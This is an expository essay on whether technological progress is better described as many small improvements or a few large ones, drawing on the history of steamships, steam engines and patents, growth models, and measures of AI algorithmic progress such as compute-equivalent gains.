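# Many small improvements or a few large ones: whether the distinction in technological progress is only a way of speaking

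## What the two descriptions say

As technologies improve, engines burn less fuel for the same work, and computer programs need less machine time for the same job. People who study the record disagree about how this happens. Some see many small improvements adding up, and others see a few large ones with minor refinements in between. Forecasters care about the difference because a steady rate of progress is easy to project, and *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* argues that many small, independent discoveries tend to average out into one. Progress can leap or stall if most of it comes from a few large discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, during a long dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the team that finds the next large one might leave its rivals far behind.

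An imaginary brickworks gets 100 bricks out of a tonne of coal at the start of a decade and 1,000 at the end. One engineer describes the decade as a single tenfold improvement, the new kiln. A colleague who kept the logbook describes it as about 24 improvements of 10% each (100 × 1.1^24 is about 985 bricks). They agree on the coal, the bricks and the dates, so they may differ only in how they count improvements. But they might also disagree about whether the twelfth change would have been any use without the eleventh, which can't be settled by comparing output at the start and end of the decade.

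### Improvements, measures and baselines

From here on, an *improvement* means a change in method or design that raises performance on a stated measure or lowers the cost of reaching it. Buying more coal doesn't count. The distinction is harder to draw in AI. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines a company that trains large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and runs its chips at 60% of their capacity. When it buys more chips, the new connections cause problems and the figure drops to 40%. Clever programming then brings it back to 60%. Byrnes would rather count this repair under "more chips" than as a 1.5-fold improvement, because the company ended at the efficiency it started from, and counting both the hardware and the repair would count the same progress twice.

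The *unit of counting* is the rule for what counts as one improvement. The first engineer counts kiln designs, and the second counts steps of 10%. Someone else might count patents and get seven, or count logbook entries and get three hundred.

The *measure* is the quantity in which somebody records progress, and the choice of measure can change which steps count as large. In bricks per tonne of coal, the first of the 24 steps adds 10 bricks (100 to 110) and the last adds about 90 (895 to 985). In tonnes of coal per thousand bricks, the first step saves 0.91 and the last saves 0.10. So for the same kiln, the last step is about nine times as large as the first by one measure and about a ninth as large by the other. Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, gives a real case. Language models got better at predicting text at a fairly steady pace, while the length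 of text they could take in at once grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply. Whether progress in the field looks steady or sudden therefore depends on which of these one tracks.

A *baseline* is the older method against which one measures an improvement. Even ordinary percentages depend on which value one starts from. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) compares two goods priced at 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second costs 25% more than the first, but the first costs only 20% less than the second. Ho raises a related problem for algorithms. The extra computing that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results may not equal the computing that 2024 methods save when they match 2020 results, and people often confuse the two.

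### Adding, multiplying and logarithms

Each 10% in the second engineer's list means 10% of the kiln's output just before that change, so the gains multiply. If every change instead added a flat ten bricks, which is 10% of the original hundred, 24 changes would bring the works only to 340 bricks, and it would need 90 to reach 1,000. Whether a works' gains multiply or add is a fact about its kiln, and the phrase "24 improvements of 10%" doesn't specify which.

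When gains multiply, logarithms make them easy to compare. The logarithm of a number (to base 10) is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2, and that of 1.1 is about 0.041. The useful property is that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

A chain of multiplications thus becomes a sum, and one can calculate how much each link contributes. Ordinary percentages don't allow this because they don't add up over successive changes. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia point out that two successive rises of 5% make 10.25%, and the gap widens quickly as the rises get bigger. They also prove that the logarithm, up to a choice of scale, is the only continuous measure of relative change that depends only on the ratio of new to old and adds up over successive changes. On the scale they recommend, a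 10% rise measures 9.531 and a tenfold rise measures 230.259. The second engineer's "about 24" is the ratio of these two numbers, 24.16.

The *log share* of an improvement is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. If the brickworks owed its tenfold gain to a new firing chamber, worth 5×, and drier clay, worth 2×, the chamber's log share is log 5 / log 10, or 70%, and the clay's is 30%. When the gain is counted in bricks, each improvement's contribution depends on which came first. If the chamber came first, it added 400 bricks and the clay then added 500. If the clay came first, it added 100 and the chamber then added 800. The log shares are the same in either order and with any base of logarithm.

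A drawback of log shares is that they treat the step from 100 to 110 bricks as equal to the step from 895 to 985, and the owner who pays for the coal may reasonably disagree. They are the right way to divide up a product of factors, but it takes evidence to show that the gains in a given technology form such a product.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Much of the recent argument concerns AI, where the usual measure is computation, or "compute": the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new training method is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance as a baseline. In the simplest case:

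- Old method: 3 units of computation to reach a given test score.
- New method: 1 unit to reach the same score, so the gain is 3×.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term as a common measure for comparing techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. These techniques help on such different tasks that test scores alone could not rank them.

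Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express the gain from a new method as a function of computation instead of a single number. If training by the old method takes computation C, the new method matches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that gives 2× in a small training run and 1,000× in one ten billion times larger, so the size of the improvement depends on the budget.

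Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses a looser version of the idea, measured in dollars. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei calls such gains "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Amodei writes that the leading companies frequently find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and every once in a while a very large one of about 10×. On a logarithmic scale, one 10× multiplier is worth 12.6 of the 1.2× kind, so the small ones contribute more in total only if a company finds more than 12.6 of them, on average, for each very large one. Amodei gives the sizes but no counts, so the passage is consistent with either kind contributing more.

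### Four questions inside one

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether people like the two engineers really disagree. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were. Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If they can, the dispute was at most partly verbal.

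Even without the words "large", "small" and "improvement", the engineers at the brickworks could still disagree about whether the change is divisible, meaning that a third of it would have brought some of the benefit. Thicker insulation probably is. Other changes are *indivisible*: their parts bring little or no gain until all of them are in place. A reader's comment under Hanson's post gives the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small advances went into it, each of which left the maximum yield at zero, and together they raised it to 22 kilotons. The wiki page *Lumpiness* draws the same distinction for AI. Many small insights might each make a system a bit better, so that progress is gradual, or they might do almost nothing until a threshold, when the system suddenly gets much better.

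How the parts combine is a separate question. Gundlach and colleagues state the conventional rule, by which a 2× gain and a 3× gain together make 6×. Two changes to a kiln might follow this rule. Their combined gain could also be smaller, if both prevent the same heat loss, or larger, if the hotter chamber helps only once the clay is dry. The engineers can find out by firing bricks with one change, with the other, and with both.

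*Concentration* is the share of the total gain that comes from the largest few improvements. With 24 equal steps, the top three account for an eighth of the gain in log terms. With the chamber and the clay, the top one accounts for 70%. People often call an uneven record "lumpy", but *Lumpiness* points out, with some justification, that nobody has said how uneven it has to be, or whether a bell curve qualifies without a few extreme values. Reporting the log share of the top few avoids this problem, but the result still depends on what is counted as one improvement. Anyone who treats the whole new kiln as one item will find a concentration of 100%.

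Finally, the parts may arrive together or over time. The works could make all 24 small changes during one winter shutdown, and its output would jump in the spring. Or, if it owned ten kilns, it could fit the new chamber to one each year, and a single 5× improvement would show up as a ten-year climb. How concentrated a record is therefore doesn't determine how sudden it is. For a forecast, the natural unit to count is a group of improvements that arrive together or not at all, called a *step* here.

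Gundlach and colleagues ask three separate questions: how advances interact, whether they come as "a series of small improvements, or a few large ones", and whether they follow a smooth trend or come in bursts.

### The argument that the dispute is verbal

Against all this stands a short argument, a version of which the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan applied to the great inventions. It runs:

1. Every large improvement consists of smaller ones.
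2. No unit of counting is privileged.
3. The total is the same under every unit.

Therefore "few large" and "many small" describe one history.

The two engineers may well differ only in their way of speaking. If they share the logbook and agree on what each change did, alone and in combination with the others, then they differ only in their choice of unit, like James's walkers. Other pairs may disagree about more than that. Chalmers points out that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what the people disputing it already agree about. Even two historians who both say "few large" could disagree on all four questions.

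All three premises also need qualifying. The third is a matter of arithmetic if somebody measures the whole change first and then divides it among the parts. If they measure the parts one at a time and multiply, parts whose effects overlap will give a total that the kiln never reached. The second holds for a bookkeeper, who can use any unit, but a forecaster has a reason to prefer a unit that keeps together the changes that only work together. The first is ambiguous, because "ones" could mean changes or improvements. It is close to obvious that a new kiln consists of smaller changes. Whether it consists of smaller improvements, each of which would have yielded more bricks by itself, depends on facts about kilns, and the corresponding claim about the yield of the first nuclear bomb is false.

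## Whether a great invention is more than a name

In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan argued that nobody ever invented the steamship, or that people had been inventing it for centuries and still were, as with clothes and farming. He added that a "great invention" of this sort "has no existence anyway, outside of our habits of speech and thought". In his view, words like "steamship", "telephone" and "railway" only group a huge and indefinite collection of achievements. Ballandonne (2017) quotes the passage in *On Geniuses and Heroes*, a study of Gilfillan and the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter wrote to Gilfillan that he agreed with all or nearly all of his sociology of invention, but he still described economic history as a series of revolutions.

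If Gilfillan is right, the engineer who credits all of the brickworks' progress over the decade to "the new kiln" is using one name for the many small improvements that the colleague with the logbook has listed.

### The steamship as a heap of small changes

Gilfillan argued mainly from the history of ships, which he found had changed far more through minor and even imperceptible modifications than through large new principles. He wrote that important inventions grow "by petty accretions, not by sudden and heroic creation". Engineers already knew the idea. Robert Thurston, who ran the engineering school at Cornell in the late nineteenth century, called every great invention "really an aggregation of minor inventions, or the final step of a progression" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Robert H. Thurston*). These two descriptions aren't equivalent, because the final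 step may matter more than the ones before it if nothing works until somebody takes it.

Gilfillan also pointed to duplicate inventors. W. S. Lindsay's *History of Merchant Shipping and Ancient Commerce* (1876) names Jonathan Hulls, the Marquis de Jouffroy, William Symington, James Rumsey and John Fitch, among others, ahead of Robert Fulton, the American who usually gets the credit, and traces Fulton's plan to Symington's experiments. With so many people working on the problem, no single one of them was necessary. That seems right about Fulton, but it is an odd reason for denying that the steamboat is more than a name, because Symington and Fitch are duplicates only if they invented the same thing. Gilfillan could answer that they shared only the purpose of moving a boat by steam and achieved it by different means.

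His remaining reason was that the invention of the steamboat has no date, since Fulton was neither the first to improve it nor the last. But many real differences have no exact boundary. Midnight is clearly night, even though nobody can name the minute when evening ends.

Gilfillan makes a good case against crediting an invention to a single inventor and date, which was most of his aim. But the claim that "few large" and "many small" describe the same history also requires that each small change made boats a little better at the time. This is plausible for sailing ships but harder to establish for the steamboat. Hulls patented a steamboat in 1736, and *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) reports no evidence that anybody ever tried it out. The patent may have helped inspire Symington and others, so it counts among the small changes,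 but as far as anyone knows, it didn't make any boat better at the time.

### Small insights

Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian at Harvard, extended the division from devices to the thoughts behind them. In *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (1955) he warned that people who equate invention with genius come to picture a few huge changes at long intervals, although acts of insight are "numerous, pervasive, and of very small magnitudes". He used "act of insight" to mean an unlearned act that reorganises what somebody already knows.

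The idea came from Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how people and animals grasp whole patterns. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, describes the experiments that Usher drew on. Wolfgang Köhler placed fruit beyond the reach of chimpanzees, and under the right conditions they picked up a stick lying nearby and used it. Usher's theory of invention has four stages, and Köhler's chimpanzees can illustrate all of them:

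1. *Perception of an unsatisfactory pattern.* The fruit is out of reach.
2. *Setting of the stage.* By luck or by systematic trial, everything that a solution requires comes into view together, here the fruit and the stick.
3. *The primary act of insight.* The chimpanzee sees the stick as a way to get the fruit.
4. *Critical revision.* It masters the trick and can use it again.

Usher thought that any stage of invention with enough novelty includes some insight, not only the moment with the stick. The critical revision of a real machine takes many minor insights mixed in with skilled work, so crediting the machine to one flash leaves out most of the insights.

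Usher distinguished insight from skill. A trained person can perform an act of skill at will, but an insight depends on circumstances that nobody can arrange on demand. Frank Sprague, for example, contracted to build an electric trolley system in Richmond, Virginia, by a set date. He missed the date, partly because of illness and partly because of mechanical trouble. But the important inventions had come before he signed the contract, and Usher classed the rest of the work as skill, which an engineer can reasonably promise by a certain date. Usher admitted that the distinction is hard to apply, because an observer can rarely tell whether someone could have performed an act at will. He thought that skill and insight mix too closely in work at the highest level to be separated easily.

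This helps Gilfillan less than it seems to, because a small thing can still be indivisible. A chimpanzee that only half understands how to use the stick gets no fruit. Usher described invention as a sequence of insights that leads to "a cumulative synthesis of many items which were originally independent", and the items may be useless for the purpose until they are combined. Usher thus gives good grounds for thinking that a great invention consists of smaller changes, but it is still open whether those changes are improvements.

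### Schumpeter's reply

Schumpeter is the economist people usually cite for the opposite view. "Our theory of the mechanism of change stresses discontinuity," he wrote in *Business Cycles* (1939). But he also cited Gilfillan there and said the two approaches were compatible, differing in "purpose and method only".

Schumpeter's example was the electrification of the household. It involved one break after another for the individual firms that had to set up new kinds of production, but from other standpoints it was a steady process with roots a century back. He called these the microscopic and macroscopic points of view, and compared them to calling the contour of a forest discontinuous for some purposes and smooth for others.

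Schumpeter looked closely at a smooth process and found jumps, whereas Gilfillan had found small changes within a single large one. Both can happen, and in Schumpeter's case the choice of description is free. Suppose that a town of 3,000 houses goes over to electric light at one house a day. Each household changes in an afternoon, while the town's use of electricity climbs smoothly for about eight years. Two people with the full list of houses and dates could call the change sudden or gradual without disagreeing about what happened.

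Schumpeter had used a different comparison in a letter to Gilfillan in June 1935. Electric energy, he wrote, "accumulates continuously to be released discontinuously in lightning", and innovation breaks out in the same way, however gradually its conditions have built up. In a 1944 letter to the MIT economist Rupert Maclaurin, he again explained that Usher and Gilfillan were interested in the growth of technological knowledge, which comes by imperceptible increments, while he was interested in what happens when people put new things into business practice. Ballandonne reads this as a distinction between causes and effects, which Schumpeter also took to be a division of labour between sociology and economics.

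Schumpeter used both the forest and the lightning to reconcile his view with Gilfillan's, but they support different conclusions. The forest has one edge, which people may describe in two ways. If innovation resembles the forest, Schumpeter has conceded that the distinction is only a way of speaking. A thunderstorm involves two quantities, the charge in the cloud, which builds up slowly, and the current in the bolt, which doesn't. The bolt is still sudden even if the charge took an hour to accumulate. If innovation resembles the lightning, Schumpeter has conceded that its causes are gradual but kept his discontinuity for its effects, and there is "no contradiction" with Gilfillan only because the two men were talking about different things.

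In his letters he tended to favor the comparison with lightning. The comparison also implies a threshold, because a half-charged cloud doesn't produce half a bolt. One can divide the energy of the flash equally among the minutes of charging, but that would hide the fact that most of those minutes produced no lightning.

Schumpeter granted at the end of the same passage that innovation, too, looks continuous over a long enough time. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934), he explained that he stated his problem in terms of revolutionary change more because the approach was fruitful than because economic changes had actually happened that way. Someone who thinks the whole distinction is a choice of method can fairly cite this explanation.

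### Mail coaches, railways and jet engines

The same book contains Schumpeter's best-known argument for real breaks. He wanted to study changes that shift an economy to a new equilibrium which it can't reach from the old one "by infinitesimal steps". For example, he wrote that however many mail coaches one adds, "you will never get a railway thereby". By contrast, he thought a small shop may grow into a great department store through countless small adaptations.

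The mail coach example is a weak objection to Gilfillan. Adding coaches, like buying more coal for the kiln, only gives more of the old method, so it never produces a new one. The small improvements Gilfillan had in mind would be changes to the coach itself, or to some other starting point.

The railway had a long line of working predecessors, in coal mines rather than mail transport. English collieries had horses pulling wagons along wooden rails by the early seventeenth century, and ironworks were casting iron rails in the eighteenth. These lines were worth running long before anybody put a locomotive on one. Schumpeter acknowledged that every concrete process of development "finally rests upon preceding development", but said he would set this aside and let development arise from a position without any. The clean break between coach and railway is therefore partly an assumption he made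 to simplify the theory.

But a long line of useful predecessors can still leave a gap where two changes are useful only together. In 1804 Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive hauled iron along a tramway in Wales, and its weight broke the cast-iron rails. A heavy locomotive was of little use there without stronger rails, and horses had managed well enough on the weak ones.

The jet engine is a purer case. In Arthur's description, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, a combustion system burns fuel in it to produce a fast flow of hot gas, and the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The parts depend on each other in a loop, so an engine with only two of the three produces no thrust and is worse than the piston engine and propeller it would replace.

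The gradualist can answer this too, using Arthur's definition of a technology as a means to a human purpose. Each part of a machine has a job to do, so each part is itself a technology with parts of its own, sometimes five or six layers down. Somebody may have improved compressors and turbines for other purposes before anyone built a jet. This reply supports the claim that the parts had some value somewhere, but it doesn't make them improvements in aircraft thrust. John Barber's gas turbine, which he patented in 1791, shows how long it can take to put an idea to use. Nuvolari and colleagues rank it among the leading English patents of its age for quality, but note that it had no major economic effect in the period they study, partly because the rest of the technology wasn't good enough to exploit it.

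Every large improvement thus consists of smaller changes. Those changes are often improvements too, if each can be judged by whatever measure it happened to serve. But the jet engine can't be divided into smaller improvements on the measure that made it important, no matter how its development is described.

### Macroinventions in the patent record

Economic historians have terms for the difference between the department store and the railway. In 1990 Joel Mokyr divided inventions into *microinventions*, which are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", and *macroinventions*, in which a radical new idea appears without a clear precedent, "more or less *ab nihilo*" (from nothing). He held that the two depend on each other, since macroinventions open up lines of work and microinventions make that work profitable. If inventions really fell into these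 two kinds, we would have less freedom in choosing the unit than those who call the distinction verbal suppose.

Nuvolari and colleagues tested the idea on all 13,070 English patents granted between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by combining three counts:

- how often the technical and legal literature up to the mid-nineteenth century mentioned it;
- how many of ten modern reference books on the history of technology list it;
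- how many biographical dictionaries and similar sources include its inventor.

They then treated the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions. James Watt's separate condenser, which cut the steam engine's fuel use, came first.

They conclude that the evidence supports Mokyr's distinction. Microinventions came in bunches and tended to rise with the economy's output. Macroinventions showed no bunching, which fits Mokyr's belief that they owe much to luck. Macroinventions also came earlier, with more than half appearing by 1800, compared with 16% of microinventions, as one would expect if breakthroughs led to many refinements.

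The timing is decent evidence that famous patents and ordinary ones followed different courses. The lack of bunching among the famous patents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small sample from a bunched series will seem unbunched. Nuvolari and colleagues' estimates imply that the yearly count of microinventions has about six times the variance expected from chance. If the 65 top patents had been a random draw from the same series, their variance would have exceeded the chance figure by only 2 or 3%, too little to detect in 151 years of data.

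The scores also measure prominence, and none of the three counts records whether an idea had a precedent, which is the test in Mokyr's definition. The closest check is on the patent titles, where the word "new" appears in 23% of the top group and 9.6% of the rest. But patent applicants had good reason to claim novelty, as James Hargreaves did when he described his spinning jenny as an engine "of an entire new construction (never before used)".

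Then there is the cut-off. Samuel Clegg's gasometer ranks 69th, four places or so below the line, and Charles Tennant's bleaching powder ranks 102nd. If the line moves to the top 1%, both become macroinventions. Nuvolari and colleagues report that their main results survive the move, so the choice does little harm to their statistics. It does suggest that they have cut a continuous ranking at a convenient place, and they themselves advise some caution about the threshold. (How much of the total gain comes from the top of such rankings is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

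They doubt that gas lighting, a system with several components, had one founding invention. Mokyr gives that role to Philippe Lebon's "thermolamp" and counts Clegg's work as microinvention. Yet he also accepts that some macroinventions took "a number of steps that together were necessary". This idea is more useful than that of an invention arriving from nothing, because a group of changes can be indivisible even when each change has a precedent. Such a group can also include both macroinventions and microinventions. Edmund Cartwright's power loom, a macroinvention, was a working prototype with defects that greatly limited its use, and it raised productivity substantially only after the microinventions of Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts had improved it.

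### Counting the steam engine

Gilfillan drew up for Schumpeter a list of the 500 "socially most important inventions" since 1782, and to count them he must have had at least a rough rule for what makes one invention. Three rules seem natural. One invention might be anything that somebody could discover separately, that a user could adopt separately, or that an inventor could patent separately.

The early steam engine is a good test of them. Usher traces it to the work of Torricelli and Pascal on air pressure and to Otto von Guericke's air pump, which could produce a useful vacuum. Thomas Newcomen's engine, in which air pressure pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, came later, followed by Watt's condenser. In the table below, an item is separately adoptable if the owner of a flooded mine could use it to pump more water, or pump it more cheaply, without waiting for a later item. For patents,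 the table uses the early English rule as Usher describes it, which required a manufacture to be new in England but not to be an invention.

| Item | Separately discoverable | Separately adoptable at a mine | Separately patentable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of air pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Guericke's air pump | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newcomen's engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watt's condenser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
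| **Count** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

Even these counts can vary. A historian could split the principles between Torricelli and Pascal and get five discoveries. The mine owner's count depends on the mine, since a colliery with plenty of coal to burn that it couldn't sell had little to gain from Watt's fuel savings.

How many inventions the law counts depends on the date and the country. American law let a skilled mechanic patent his improvements until a court decision in 1850, *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, required more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic had. By 1941 the Supreme Court required "the flash of creative genius". The same improvement could therefore count as an invention in 1840 but not in 1941. British patent counts also miss inventions that nobody patented there, including the spinning mule and the air balloon.

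Arthur proposes a further unit, the *base principle*, which is an idea of how to use some natural effect. He counts a technology as radically new only if it achieves its purpose through a new base principle. Radar qualifies because it detected aircraft by the radio waves they reflected, whereas earlier equipment detected their sound. Watt's engine does not qualify because it added a component to Newcomen's engine and kept the same principle. Arthur classes it as an improvement, though he remarks that improvements sometimes matter more economically than pure inventions. Nuvolari and colleagues rank Watt's patent first among 13,070, while Arthur's rule excludes it from inventions, but they do not disagree about what Watt did.

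The steamboat can be counted as one invention or as several. For a ferry owner, the smallest useful purchase was a complete boat, since an engine was no use without a way to drive the boat. But the engine, the hull and the paddle wheel each had a separate history, and several people worked on how to combine them. A single name in AI can also cover several developments, as with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models.

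The premise that no unit of counting is privileged is right if it means that no unit suits every purpose, but it doesn't follow that all units are equally good for a given purpose. A historian of ideas will want to count discoveries, and a patent lawyer has to count patents. Someone who wants to know when mines will pump more water or ferries will go faster should count the improvements that users can adopt separately, because output can't change by a smaller step than one of these. A step may be larger if several improvements arrive at once. The minimum step depends on how the parts of the machine work together, so counting the parts differently doesn't change it.

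### What changed with Fulton

Gilfillan scorned the Fulton legend, but he still placed Fulton at "the turning point in steamboat history" (quoted by Ballandonne), because progress had been slow until then and was rapid afterwards. He thought this was because Fulton made money with the *Clermont*, which began running on the Hudson in 1807, and his success persuaded other inventors that steamboats were worth their time. Lindsay's *History of Merchant Shipping and Ancient Commerce* credits Fulton with being the first to run a steam vessel regularly, but John Fitch had run a passenger service on the Delaware in the summer of 1790. Fitch lost money, and no comparable rush to develop steamboats followed.

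Gilfillan can make this concession and still criticize hero-worship. Fulton's boat may have contained very little that was new, and the large technical leap described in schoolbooks may never have happened. But the concession does limit what he can claim for accretion. Suppose a historian divides the steamboat into a thousand petty changes and dates each one. If Gilfillan is right about the pace, the dates will be sparse before 1807 and crowded afterwards. The list of small changes would then still show a turning point, even if the historian never used the words "great invention".

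## How separate improvements combine into a total

If the brickworks' 24 gains of 10% multiply, regrouping them does not change the total, because neither the order nor the grouping of factors affects their product. Sorting the gains by season into four batches of six gives four improvements of about 77% each, and sorting them into two batches of twelve gives two improvements of about 3.14× each. Both end at 985 bricks. To that extent, the third premise of the verbal argument, that the total is the same under every unit of counting, is a matter of arithmetic.

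The arithmetic requires each change to be worth 10% regardless of which others are already in place. One well-known model of growth assumes this, and it shows how large a total separate improvements can produce when the assumption holds.

### Frequent small innovations and rare large ones

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in which an economy climbs a *quality ladder*. Each innovation moves the best available product up one rung, and each rung multiplies productivity by the same factor, γ (gamma), which is greater than 1. Innovations arrive at random, on average λ (lambda) of them a year. In the full model λ rises with the number of people doing research, but holding that number fixed makes the average growth rate easy to derive. If N innovations arrive in t years, then

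productivity at the end = productivity at the start × γ^N

Economists usually measure growth in natural logarithms (ln), whose base is about 2.718, because small differences in them are close to ordinary percentages. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(end) − ln(start) = N × ln γ

The average value of N is λt, so dividing by the number of years gives

average growth per year = λ ln γ

A small γ with a large λ can therefore produce the same average growth as a large γ with a small λ. Suppose that innovations of 10% arrive at the brickworks 2.416 times a year on average. Average growth is then 2.416 × ln 1.1, or 0.23 a year. If tenfold innovations arrive once a decade on average instead, average growth is 0.1 × ln 10, also 0.23 a year, but growth varies much more from decade to decade.

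Other things in the model do depend on the size of innovations. The scientific background to the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aghion and Howitt shared with Joel Mokyr, stresses the disruption beneath aggregate growth figures, as new technologies take business from old ones. Each innovator in the model leads the market until the next one arrives, which takes on average about five months with the 10% innovations and ten years with the tenfold ones.

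The price a leading firm can charge depends on γ, not λ. Its predecessor can still sell the older product at cost, so the leading firm can charge only as much extra as its higher quality is worth to a customer. If both products cost the same to make, and a customer's output rises with the square root of the quantity used, the customer will pay up to γ² times as much for the new product. A 10% innovation therefore allows a markup of 21% over cost. A tenfold innovation would allow a far higher markup, but raising the price also reduces sales, and under these assumptions the firm earns most by charging twice its cost, a markup of 100%.

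Describing the tenfold innovation as 24 innovations of 10% wouldn't bring the markup down to 21%, because the customer compares the new product with the best one a rival can offer, and the firm holds all 24 gains at once. So although the growth rate gives no reason to prefer any unit of counting, the model has a natural unit for prices, which is the whole lead a firm gains over the firm it displaces.

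### Constant percentages or constant amounts

When successive improvements are equal in percentage terms, the latest one always adds the largest absolute amount. The last seven of the kiln's 24 steps, for example, supplied more than half of the bricks that the works added over the decade. In a series of doublings, the latest always adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that for whole economies the absolute amounts stay constant. He studied *total factor productivity*, roughly how much an economy produces from a given quantity of capital and labor. Economists don't measure it directly, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains. They take the growth of output, subtract what comes from additional capital and labor, and attribute the remainder to productivity.

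Philippon finds that American productivity has risen by about 0.0245 a year since 1947, taking its 1947 level as 1. That was a gain of 2.45% in the first year. By 2019 productivity had reached about 2.76, so the same yearly amount was a gain of only 0.9%. Philippon thinks this slowdown puzzles economists only because they use the wrong benchmark, which is growth by a constant percentage.

To compare the two views, he imagined two forecasters in 1983 who have the data since 1947. George assumes that productivity grows by a constant percentage, and Daniela assumes that it grows by a constant amount. Their lines fit the past about equally well, but Daniela's forecast for 1984 to 2019 is much better. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the exponential and additive models more formally, using American data from 1890 to 2022 and letting the trend change over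 time in both. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight. From the 1970s the weight shifted to the additive model, which had nearly all of it by the end of the record. On an index that starts at 1 in 1890, the typical error of a ten-year forecast was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one.

How large a change looks can depend greatly on the scale used. Jones and colleagues find a break in the American record around 1930, which Philippon links to the large-scale use of electricity. In absolute amounts, the trend rose from about 0.02 a year before the break to about 0.07 by 1950, more than tripling. In percentages, it rose from about 1.5% to about 2%, an increase of a third. A historian could use the same productivity figures to call the break a revolution or a modest acceleration.

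George and Daniela disagree about the next gain as well as past ones. George expects it to be proportional to the level that productivity has already reached, and Daniela doesn't. If they disagreed only about the past, their dispute would be verbal, since anybody can convert amounts into percentages. In 2022 Philippon calculated what each rule implied for American output between 2020 and 2060 if the population stayed constant. Output would double under George's exponential rule and grow to 1.59 times its starting level under Daniela's additive rule.

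The exponential and additive models also differ in how improvements affect later ones. Philippon asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, productivity today would be 58% higher, because the early gain would have enlarged every later one. Under additive growth, it would be 10% higher. He considers 58% implausible because it implies that getting electricity twenty years sooner would have roughly doubled American output today. This argument appeals to intuition, and the forecasting record is better evidence.

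Philippon warns against the common argument that growth is exponential because one invention makes others easier. A microscope may help researchers find new molecules, which then improve people's health, but this chain of benefits is limited. For exponential growth, the molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes, in a repeating cycle. Jones and colleagues conclude that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge but do not multiply it".

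A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* reports the criticism that exponential curves fit longer records better, and that the straight line does better on recent data mainly because of what Philippon assumed about random errors. Jones and colleagues partly answer the second point, because the errors of 0.26 and 0.40 come from a comparison that ignores how uncertain each model was about its forecasts. The first point gets some support from Philippon's own finding that the yearly increments changed around 1650 to 1700, around 1830 and around 1930, since a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential curve over a long period. Jones and colleagues also grant that they couldn't reject a model with a gentler upward curve.

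Even a perfectly straight line for the whole economy wouldn't show that individual improvements add. Improvements that multiply will produce a straight line if they shrink in percentage terms at the right pace or arrive less and less often.

### Dividing a joint gain

The firing chamber and the drier clay were a simple case earlier because they didn't interact. Suppose now that they do, because wet clay cracks in the hotter chamber. The old kiln makes 100 bricks per tonne of coal. The new chamber alone raises that to 400, dry clay alone raises it to 125, and both together raise it to 1,000.

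An engineer who tests each change alone and multiplies the results expects 4 × 1.25 = 5 times the output, or 500 bricks, but the kiln produces 1,000. Multiplying separately measured gains underestimates the total here and overestimates it when the changes overlap.

Counting the 1,000 bricks gives the total, but there is now no single answer to how much of it each improvement contributed. In every row of the table below, the factors multiply to 10, but the log shares differ.

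| Order of credit | Chamber | Clay | Chamber's log share | Clay's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber first | 4× | 2.5× | 60% | 40% |
| Clay first | 8× | 1.25× | 90% | 10% |
| Average of the two orders | 5.66× | 1.77× | 75% | 25% |

Crediting the changes in the order in which the works adopted them is reasonable for a chronological record of the kiln's output, but it makes the chamber's importance depend on when the works happened to install it. The clay's share would have been four times as large if the works had waited to dry its clay until after it installed the new chamber.

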